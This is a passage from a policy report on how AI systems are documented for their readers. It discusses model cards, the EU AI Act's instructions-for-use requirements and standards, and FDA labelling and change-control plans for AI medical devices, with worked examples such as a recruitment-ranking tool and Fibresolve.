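Developers already produce shorter versions of their cards, but these can be as hard to read as the full cards. OpenAI published the seven points about Astra as a separate safety overview with a link to the full card. The seventh point is that Astra achieves a "Pareto improvement" in handling harmful and harmless requests. This economics term means that the model got better at one without getting worse at the other, and OpenAI could have written that without using more space.

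*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious attempt at layering. It describes a website that gathers test results for AI models from many sources and presents them in one mode for researchers and another for people such as policymakers. Each score comes with signals about whether outsiders could reproduce it, how fully its source documented it, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with others. Readers can also trace a headline claim to its source. In one example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is based on a smaller version, MATH-500.

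The team reviewed 52 papers to decide what to include, then interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff at nine organisations who use such results. The number of interviews is given as 12 in the paper's main text and ten in its abstract. The team asked interviewees which items they couldn't work without and which were merely helpful. Audience analysis like this is rare in AI documentation, though it didn't extend to people who just use a chatbot.

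The site covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to repeat the test is missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A policymaker would learn from the site how far to trust a score, but the site was not built to show what the score means for a hospital or a school.

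In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose a separate short card for lawmakers and officials. It would cover the model's purpose, data, performance, known limitations, foreign competitors and effects on society. They want Congress to authorise NIST to write the template. Federal agencies would adapt it, and companies would adopt it voluntarily in return for public recognition. They take their definitions from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

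Their sample rewrite of Meta's Llama 3.1 card shows how hard this is. The card calls the model an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". The plain version explains that the model uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text, then discusses pronouns and adjectives. The words are easier, but the information is no more useful to a senator drafting a bill. The rewrite also adds that humans did not manually monitor the base model's training, which the passage from Meta doesn't mention. ISO's definition of plain language starts with what readers need, which here might be what the model is bad at and who has checked.

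Their other example is more convincing. LAION, a non-profit, publishes huge collections of captioned images for training AI, and a 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in its data. A model trained on LAION's images had over a million downloads in September 2024, but its card doesn't mention the study. The card warns of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" and advises people to use the links "with caution and at your own risk", which has the same defect as the grinder manual's "take care". LAION had a more useful fact for anyone planning to rely on a filter for harmful images. When it checked the filter on a sample of 3,000 captioned images, the filter caught only four of the 12 it should have caught.

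## The EU AI Act's instructions for use

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that supply AI systems the EU classes as high-risk to provide instructions for use, and lists what the instructions must contain. EU legislators postponed this obligation in July 2026, so no company has to comply before 2 December 2027. California and New York require developers to report on their most capable models, but not to provide a manual.

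### Who writes them and who reads them

An AI system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring people's credit and several kinds of police work. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale.

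The provider writes the instructions for the deployer. The Act doesn't count people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity as deployers, and the *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), keeps this exception. The exception covers someone who edits their CV with a chatbot, but a supermarket chain that buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer.

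Article 13 treats the "deployer" as one reader, but several people can fill that legal role at once. At a supermarket chain that uses recruitment software, for example, a manager decides whether to buy the software, an administrator connects it to the company's records, and recruiters look at its rankings every day. A technical writer would plan different text for each of them.

The instructions have more legal force than most manuals. Article 26 requires deployers to use and monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, so the provider writes part of its customer's legal duties. This gives providers a reason to write "check every ranking by hand", which shifts the blame for errors to the customer even though a recruiter with 3,000 applications won't do this. Article 9 limits this tactic by setting the same order of measures as machinery safety, so providers can't use instructions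 in place of technically feasible design changes.

A provider's description of its system can also determine whether the system is high-risk, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company sells a general office assistant and never mentions recruitment, the assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. But a deployer that repurposes it to rank job applicants becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the duty to write instructions.

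### The quality words

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. These terms closely match six of the seven quality principles in IEC/IEEE 82079-1, if relevance is treated as equivalent to minimalism. The missing principle is consistency, which matters because a recruiter who reads about a "match score" on one page and a "suitability rating" on another can't tell whether they are the same number.

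Article 13 requires instructions for use to be "comprehensible to deployers", which could be a demanding test. US law uses a similar phrase for medicines, and the FDA used it as the basis for comprehension studies with numerical targets. A European authority could ask a provider how it knows that deployers understand the instructions, but Article 13 does not require the provider to check.

Under Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should consider what their target deployers need and can be expected to know. They should include examples where appropriate, for instance of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid, and write in a language that deployers easily understand. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but don't bind anyone by themselves.

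Article 13 lets providers supply the instructions in digital form. The EU's new Machinery Regulation is stricter. According to *New EU Regulations* (2024), a guide for technical writers from the software company Quanos, machine makers must provide paper instructions on request and give non-professional users most of the safety information in print. The looser rule makes sense for software, which people use on a screen anyway.

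### What the instructions must contain

Article 13 lists 12 items that instructions for use must contain at a minimum. Six apply to every high-risk system, and the other six carry a condition such as "where applicable" or "when appropriate". The examples here are for an invented product that ranks job applicants.

| Item | Always required? | What the provider might write |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Yes | An address, and a number for reporting faults |
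| Intended purpose | Yes | Ranking applications for shop-floor jobs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what affects them | Yes | How many suitable people it misses, and that scanned CVs make this worse |
| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Yes | It ranks people with career breaks too low |
| Features that help explain an output | Where applicable | A list of the qualifications that raised or lowered a rank |
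| Performance for particular groups | When appropriate | Results by age and sex |
| Specifications for input data, or facts about the training and test data | When appropriate | CVs in English or German, as text files |
| Information for interpreting the output | Where applicable | A rank compares applicants for one vacancy only |
| Changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | If any | Retraining every March on new applications |
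| Human oversight measures | Yes | How to overrule a ranking |
| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates | Yes | Install updates within 30 days |
| How to collect, store and read the logs | Where relevant | Where the software records each ranking |

The list is much more demanding than the draft NIST standard, whose base template requires developers only to identify their model. A provider that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

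Providers must cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from the intended purpose. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a shop manager might use old rankings to choose whom to make redundant. IEC/IEEE defines intended use as whatever the supplier has listed, which excludes the manager's use, but the Act requires the provider to anticipate it.

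The accuracy item leaves a loophole because the provider chooses the metric. Suppose 1,000 people apply for work at the supermarket chain and 100 of them are suitable. The software shortlists 100 people, 80 of them suitable, so it wrongly leaves out 20 people and wrongly includes 20. It is right about 960 of the 1,000, and the provider can truthfully declare 96% accuracy. But it has missed one in five suitable applicants, and software that rejected everybody would still score 90%. A provider that declared only the 96% would still have named a metric and a level. People could disagree about whether the figure would be "clear" and "comprehensible to deployers", but a test with a few recruiters would settle it.

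The oversight item comes closest to requiring actual instructions. It refers to Article 14, under which the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to describe their oversight measures, though they could do it in a paragraph of general assurances. Written as a task, the same item might look like this:

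> **To check a ranking before you reject anyone:**
> 1. Open the applications below the cut-off and read every tenth one.
> 2. If you would interview the person, select "Move to shortlist" and type your reason.
> 3. If you move six or more people for one vacancy, stop using the ranking for that vacancy and call us.

The limit in step 3 follows from the accuracy figures. The software missed 20 suitable people among the 900 it rejected, so a recruiter who reads a tenth of the rejections should find about two of them. If the software were performing as declared, the recruiter would find six or more only about 1% of the time.

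The item on planned changes covers products that learn or change after sale. If the provider describes future changes during the conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements before sale, it must also tell deployers about them in the instructions. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. Many ordinary updates are neither planned nor substantial modifications, but they can still make a step in the instructions wrong.

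### How the Act compares with a manual standard

The Act specifies in detail what a manual must contain but gives little guidance on how to produce one. It does best on defining content for a known kind of reader, and worst on testing, among the six requirements from the manual and warning standards.

| Requirement | What the Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined reader | The deployer, with a recital on what deployers can be expected to know | Any duty to study deployers, or to separate the people within one |
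| Task-based steps | Items on oversight, maintenance and logs | A duty to write them as steps |
| Complete hazard statements | The circumstances that may lead to a risk | Consequence, way of avoiding it and signal word |
| Plain language | "Clear" and "comprehensible" | A method for achieving either |
| Testing on readers | Nothing | The whole requirement |
| Maintained document | A duty to keep the technical documentation up to date, which includes the instructions | A rule for telling deployers what has changed |

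The gap in hazard statements is easy to miss because the item on risks looks thorough. A provider could meet its wording with "Performance may be lower for applicants with career breaks." A complete version takes three sentences:

> The software ranks people with career breaks too low. You could reject a suitable person and break discrimination law. Read these applications yourself.

The Act defines harm better than ANSI's severity scale, which covers only bodily injury. CEN's draft takes its definition from a companion draft on risk management, and it includes interference with fundamental rights, which can be psychological, societal or economic. No one has yet turned this definition into a scale for deciding which of two such harms deserves the stronger warning.

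The lack of method is partly deliberate, because EU product laws usually set out what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. A standard for Article 13 that required providers to test instructions on deployers could close most of the gaps in the table without any change to the Act.

### The standards meant to supply the detail

The Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk rules, including on "transparency and information provisions for users of AI systems". Each harmonised standard will have an annex showing which clause covers which requirement of the Act, so a provider can see which legal duties it meets by following the standard.

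The standard on instructions for use, prEN 18229-2, is Part 2 of CEN's trustworthiness framework. *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes it as a draft. The abstract in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service, but it doesn't mention 82079-1 or reader testing.

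Part 1, on logging, is publicly further along. CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and a standards catalogue forecasts publication at the end of May 2027. The draft has clauses on instructions for use and technical documentation. Anyone who follows it must also follow three other standards, on quality management, logging and risk management. The manual standard, 82079-1, is not among them, so the clause on instructions for use does not bring in its rules on preparation and testing. The draft also has a version-control error, with the number 18229-1 on its cover and 18226-1 in its page headers.

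Part 1 shows how a standard can make a general duty specific. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. CEN's draft requires the provider to consider whether a harm would be irreversible and, if so, to keep the logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause. A standard for Article 13 could similarly link reader testing to the severity of the possible harm, for instance by requiring tests with real recruiters whenever a misunderstood instruction could lead to unlawful discrimination.

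The international standard ISO/IEC 12792:2025 is a taxonomy of the information that different people may need about an AI system. It explains what each element means and whom it serves. Like the fixed headings on a medicine label, it helps providers decide what a document should cover, but a provider could use every category and still write instructions that no recruiter understands.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is producing templates and has already published a technical report on documenting AI systems, TR 104 119. Slides by Jankovic (2026), *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems*, record that the chair of the committee responsible presented the work in Nicosia in January. The committee now wants to test its approach on real cases. ETSI's *Documenting EU AI Act Compliance* invites companies to submit high-risk systems and general-purpose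 models, and promises them documentation that complies with the Act in return. *Share your AI use case*, a notice in the technical writers' magazine tcworld, says that participation is free and that cases from medical devices, cybersecurity and product safety are especially welcome.

Trying a template on real products before publishing it is good practice, but ETSI's call concentrates on technical documentation, the file that shows authorities how a system complies. Assessors read that file, and a template that satisfies them may not help a recruiter. An ETSI technical report also doesn't give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the promise of compliant documentation depends on ETSI's reading of the law. *AI Cards*, a research proposal in the Commission's publications repository, would similarly record a system's specifications, context of use and risk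 management in a format that both people and software can read.

### What technical writers asked for

tekom Europe, the association of technical communicators, sent the European Parliament a position paper in March 2024, a few days before Parliament endorsed the Act. Sean Power, a technical writer, later presented its themes to members. According to Power, in *AI Act and the tekom Europe position paper*, they included:

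- quality standards for documentation and instructions about the use of generative AI
- minimum requirements for how companies create technical documentation and instructions for AI in general
- requirements for AI that an organisation builds for its own use
- more detail on the Act's simplified documentation form, including who will create it.

The request about how companies create instructions is the most important, because 82079-1 regulates that process and the Act does not. Power said the final text resolved some of tekom's concerns but not others. The Act defines a provider to include an organisation that puts its own AI system into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is therefore both provider and deployer, and has to produce instructions for its own staff. The simplified form for small companies covers their technical documentation and does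 not replace instructions for use.

tekom has since published a white paper of about 25 pages on the Act. tekom's *Publikationen 2026* (2026), its catalogue, lists high-risk systems, general-purpose models, AI competence and the roles of the people involved as the main subjects.

Other advice to technical writers gives the manual little prominence among the documents they must produce. *What the EU AI Act means for tech writers* (Murugesan, 2025) lists seven kinds of material that writers will produce, starting with the system's algorithms and ending with how to use the system. The article also wrongly claims that all providers must give deployers instructions for use, when Article 13 requires them only for high-risk systems. Quanos more accurately warns writers that the Act often requires more information than operating instructions now contain.

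BAUER GROUP's *Transparency for Deployers* describes the company's plan to include its instructions for use in its existing product documentation, which business customers receive as a technical data sheet with extra sections for the Act. This saves work and keeps the AI information with the rest of the product information, as a manual writer would want. The risk is that a data sheet is designed for looking things up and has no natural place for the steps a person follows when a ranking looks wrong.

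### Why the dates moved

Article 13 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to the products in Annex I a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the final act corresponds to that position (European Parliament, 2026). The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

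| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The main reason was that the standards were late. Without them, providers would have had to interpret the law alone and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. The Commission also pointed to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that the Commission had first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which let companies plan, but the rules could begin before the standards are ready. If CEN publishes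 Part 1 on schedule, providers will have about six months to apply it before December 2027.

The argument for waiting is stronger for some requirements than for others. Without an agreed measure, a provider can't easily tell whether a system is robust enough. But the Omnibus did not change Article 13, according to the Commission's page on the article, which marks every amended passage. The 12 items are the same as in 2024, and a provider could write instructions from them now. If the standard later requires reader tests, running them and revising the text will be much less work than starting again.

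The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 and whose design never changes significantly may therefore never need instructions under Article 13. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

### Companies that build on general-purpose models

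Many high-risk systems will contain a general-purpose model from another company. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it.

The document must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which are mostly about connecting the model to other software:

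| What a reader might ask | Article 13, for deployers | Annex XII, for companies that build on a model |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Intended purpose | Intended tasks, and the kinds of system it can go into |
| What may I not do with it? | Foreseeable misuse that creates risks | The acceptable use policy |
| How do I connect it? | Input specifications, hardware | Technical means of integration, formats and maximum input size |
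| What data did it learn from? | When appropriate | Type, source and selection of the data |
| How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, with metrics | Not listed |
| How can a person overrule it? | Oversight measures | Not listed |

Omitting the error rates is defensible up to a point. A developer can't know how often its model will misjudge applicants for supermarket jobs, and the company that builds the recruitment tool has to measure that anyway. But some failures, such as guessing when the model lacks an answer, carry over to every product that uses the model, and the developer is best placed to measure them. The general duty to explain limitations should cover these figures, even though they are not on the list. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but a small software company may have little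 power to negotiate that with a large AI developer.

Most large developers comply with Article 53 through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined but must still comply with the article by other means. The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the information the Act requires about a model. The form marks whether each entry is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Energy-use figures, for instance, go to the authorities.

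Marking who each entry is for is a basic form of audience analysis, and system cards would be easier to use if they did the same. The Code also requires signatories to update the form when the model changes, keep earlier versions for ten years, and normally answer a builder's request for further information within 14 days. A builder whose product starts to behave differently can therefore ask what changed. These rules don't require the developer to publish the form, so a recruiter or an applicant may never see it.

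### Consumers and the people a system judges

People who use a chatbot at home get much less from the Act. According to the European Commission, Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI. A notice that reads "You are chatting with an AI system" satisfies this rule, even though a parent can't learn from it how often the chatbot gets a medicine dose wrong. Other EU laws cover some consumer products. Quanos notes that the General Product Safety Regulation requires clear instructions and safety information unless people can use the product safely without them. That regulation would apply to a kitchen gadget with AI inside.

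The applicants ranked by the supermarket chain's software are not deployers either, so they have no right to the instructions for use. The chain must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant harmed by such a decision can also ask the chain to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists this among deployers' duties.

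The applicant gets an explanation only after the decision, and only if they ask for one. The explanation also depends on the provider having told the chain how to explain a ranking, which Article 13 requires only "where applicable". If the provider decides that its software has no features that help explain an output, the recruiter can tell the applicant that the software ranked them 140th and that the chain interviewed the top 100, but not why the software ranked them 140th.

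## Labelling AI medical devices that change after clearance

The EU AI Act lets a provider plan some changes to its system before selling it. The FDA has a full procedure based on the same idea for medical devices that use AI. A maker can get the agency's permission for an update before building it, as long as it tests the update as promised and corrects the label. The FDA's rules come closer to the standards for product manuals than any other current rules for AI documents.

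### What the FDA expects of a device label

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices from 2023 and earlier, and 668 of them took this route. A new kind of device with moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

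Whatever the route to market, the label must give users enough information to use the device safely for its intended purpose. The user is assumed to be an ordinary person for products sold to the public and a licensed practitioner for prescription devices. A device is "misbranded", and illegal to sell, if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect, which is a stricter rule than most model cards face.

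The FDA also wants makers to check that people can operate the device. The maker lists users' tasks and treats a task as critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. A device with a critical task should be tested with people like its intended users. They use the device itself, unlike participants in a comprehension study for a medicine, who answer questions about its label. If there is no critical task, the maker can choose how to evaluate the device.

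### The January 2025 draft and its sample card

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) applies these principles to AI. It tells makers to treat missing or unclear information as a risk in itself. Doctors often can't check an AI recommendation. The FDA expects more errors when users have little training in reading a model's output, when they must act urgently, when no biological mechanism explains the result, and when the model keeps changing. A maker that tests whether its label controls such a risk should show that users can find and apply the information, which is close to ISO's definition of plain language.

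The FDA's draft defines users to include the technician who installs the software and the administrator who decides how a hospital will use it, as well as doctors, patients and caregivers. The label should suit their reading level, explain what the output means, give known limitations and report performance for important groups of patients. Unlike the draft NIST standard, the FDA's draft calls for instructions, for example on preparing the input data. It warns that a hospital and a maker may both record a patient's "sex" but mean different things, one using sex at birth and the other what the patient reported.

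An appendix contains a filled-in model card for invented software that screens patients for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The FDA says it designed the card for non-technical readers, based on research with users, and that makers don't have to use it. The card is better than most on Hugging Face. It notes that the validation study excluded patients with pacemakers and that only 10% of participants were under 40. It also tells hospitals to run the software on a subset of patients for a month before using it on everyone. Every six months the software recalculates its own performance and emails the hospital if the result is outside the expected range.

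However, the finished card has no entry for instructions for use, although the FDA's list of contents includes one. It also reports accuracy as four percentages without explaining them. The longer public summary that goes with it is more helpful because it gives patient counts. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the software finds 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 healthy people.

One of the four percentages could mislead a careful doctor. The card gives 55.3% as the share of flagged patients who have Disease X, but this is true only if about a fifth of the people tested have it. If 1,000 people were tested at a clinic where one person in 20 has the disease, the software would find 42 of the 50 cases and wrongly flag about 162 of the other 950 people, so only about 21% of the flagged patients would have the disease. The card mentions the 20% rate only in its description of the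 training data.

If Disease X can kill, a hazard statement for the card could read:

> **WARNING**
> This software misses about 16 of every 100 patients who have Disease X. A missed patient could die without treatment. If a patient is at high risk, order a heart ultrasound even when the software's result is negative.

In its text, the FDA already advises doctors not to rule out further tests for high-risk patients after a negative result. The rewrite adds the rate and the consequence.

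The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to the trade guide *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). An FDA planning list puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency intends to publish if resources allow. Final guidance wouldn't bind makers either, but it would describe what reviewers expect.

### Describing a change in advance

A maker normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software improved by retraining. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised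 in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, explains the process. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the August edition, stress that the permission covers only the changes specified in the plan.

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, is an example. The software analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised it to provide additional information when doctors refer patients for further assessment, so it doesn't make the diagnosis alone. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version and an update made under a plan. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

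The first part of a plan is the description of modifications. The December 2024 edition recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These could include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients within the approved population. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will change automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

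Imvaria planned a single change to Fibresolve, which used only the scan in version 1. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. If the FVC is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

It is unclear when the FDA first approved this plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the original authorisation, which they date to 2024. However, the FDA (2025) database lists a separate clearance, dated 7 November 2025, for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", where PCCP stands for predetermined change control plan. The FDA wrote in its clearance letter that this decision included clearing the plan. Imvaria may have revised an earlier plan, or the paper may have the history wrong. A hospital would need to know which is true to determine which plan governs its software.

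### Testing the change

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the tests and pass marks before the new version exists. The maker keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It compares the new version with the original as well as the previous version, so that small declines don't add up unnoticed. If the new version fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker should record the failure and abandon the change. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

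Imvaria tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. To pass, version 2 had to find more than 30% of the IPF cases and rule out IPF in more than 80% of the patients without it. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

| Result in 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF cases found, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
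| Other patients wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 (13.4%) | 26 (12.0%) |

The versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance, but Imvaria only had to show that the update was not worse by more than ten points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily. A ten-point margin is generous for software that finds only 41% of cases, because a version could be measurably worse than its predecessor and still pass.

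Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison precise, but the patients' records came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. The FDA asks makers how they will supplement old data so that tests reflect current patients and care. Supplementing the data matters more with each update tested on the same patients.

### Telling users and updating the label

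According to the December 2024 edition, the label should state from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update could change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the label should describe it, summarise the device's current performance and the data behind it, and explain how users will learn of changes, such as through a version history or revised instructions.

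The label should describe only the version the customer has. The FDA warns that mentioning a change the maker hasn't yet made could confuse people, and that claiming to have made it could leave the device misbranded. Makers must give a new version a new identifier if the device has to carry one. In an appendix, the FDA asks whether users can read the new label before installing an update, whether they can refuse the update, and how they will see the version number beside a result.

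These rules make the last of the six requirements, keeping the document up to date, much easier to enforce than it is under the voluntary 82079-1. Under a change plan, updating the label is a planned step in updating the device, and a maker that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. The rules are weaker on testing the label with readers. The guidance requires pass marks for the software's performance, but its main provision on users is a question about how a maker may need to address "clinical usability".

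An update notice for Fibresolve could be short:

> **Version 2: enter the patient's age, sex and FVC**
> Fibresolve now uses these as well as the scan. If you leave out the FVC, it uses the scan alone, as version 1 did.
>
> **Do not rule out IPF because of a negative result.** In our test on thin-slice scans, version 2 missed 17 of 40 patients with IPF. A missed diagnosis can delay treatment.

The notice doesn't mention that version 2 is more accurate than version 1, which missed 18 of the same 40 patients, because a doctor would do nothing differently. The new inputs and the remaining misses matter more. A fuller label should add that both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose FVC was more than 75% of the normal value, the patients a doctor is likely to see early in the disease.

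### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes summaries for most devices it authorises. Hospitals, patient groups and researchers can read these, while the label goes to customers. In the review of 691 devices, the summaries included the size of the study sample for 46.7%, an assessment of bias for 8.7% and the participants' demographics for 4.5%. Summaries for six devices described a randomised trial.

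Summaries for newer devices report patient demographics somewhat more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that the device classifies correctly. Only 16.7% reported a change plan. The paper suggests that makers were unsure how to use the plans, but timing probably mattered too, since the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, after makers had submitted nearly all of these devices.

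These audits show what a hospital can find out before it buys, but not how good the labels are, because a figure missing from the summary may be in the manual. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders little help in judging whether a device is fair.

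*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. For nearly all of them, even an excellent label couldn't tell a doctor whether using the device improves patient outcomes, because that evidence doesn't exist.

### Labels for hospital prediction tools

Many hospital prediction tools come as part of electronic health record software and never go through FDA review. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for tools like these, borrowing from medicine labels. Their example was a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unlike most model cards, the label has a section for uses and directions and another for warnings, including when to stop using the model.

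The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, later made some of this information compulsory. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC's HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified health software to give selected users information about their predictive tools, including how to use a tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. ONC calls these items "source attributes". The requirement took effect around the end of 2024.

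About a year later ONC proposed to abolish it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says one of those revisions would "fully remove" the AI "model card" requirements. The office wants to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds two reasons, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In August 2026 ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal.

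There is little evidence that clinicians read these labels or treat patients differently because of them, so the complaint about clinical utility has some force. But a year is a short time to produce such evidence, and HTI-1 promised access to a limited set of users, so the labels were never likely to reach every doctor. The main benefit may come earlier, when a hospital committee chooses a tool or decides how closely to monitor it. ONC could have tested the labels' effect on both doctors and committees. For doctors, it could have compared one group using a sepsis tool with a Model Facts label and another using the tool without it, much as the Dartmouth researchers tested drug adverts with and without a box of facts.

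The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, offers a voluntary model card that covers much of the same information. If HTI-1's requirement is removed, developers will have little reason to fill in the card unless hospitals insist on it.

### The need for a narrow use

A change plan works because the device has a narrow intended use, and US law requires every planned change to stay within it. In one hypothetical FDA example, a device sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its maker can retrain it under a plan to reduce false alarms. If the retrained software can also predict instability, the maker has to apply again before it can claim that ability. In another example, a device helps doctors assess skin lesions. The maker can add new smartphones under its plan, but it needs a new application to offer the software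 directly to patients.

Even for narrow devices, a change plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this objection to a proposal that would bring such plans into EU device law, since innovative AI often develops in ways its makers didn't anticipate when they applied. Many makers sell a model that never changes to avoid a new assessment under the current EU rules.

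Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no result for a single question. Imvaria had good evidence of the correct results because surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7% of the test patients. A general-purpose chatbot handles many kinds of questions, so its developer could not describe every change in advance or set a pass mark for each.

A device built on a general-purpose model can have a narrow use. Suppose a company sells software that lists a patient's allergies from their medical records, using a language model from another developer. The company could stay on one fixed version of the model and include a switch to the next version in its change plan. It might promise to test the new version on 500 stored records, and to switch only if the software missed no more allergies than before and listed none that weren't in the records.

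The rest of the plan would be harder to write. The FDA asks how the maker will retrain the model and with what data, and the device company may know neither. Doctors might type questions about doses into software that the company had tested only on allergies, which the company could prevent by removing the text box. The company would also depend on the model's developer to keep the old version running. If the developer withdrew it before the new one passed the test, the company would have no authorised version to sell. Its contract should guarantee access to the old model until the replacement has passed and the new label is ready.

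## Warnings to chatbot users in lawsuits and state laws

Unlike a doctor using an AI device, a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home has no medical training and no label that the FDA can enforce, and no agency approves the notices on the screen. In the United States, injured people and their families are asking courts to decide what chatbot companies should have warned them about, and state legislators have begun to prescribe some notices.

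### The duty to warn

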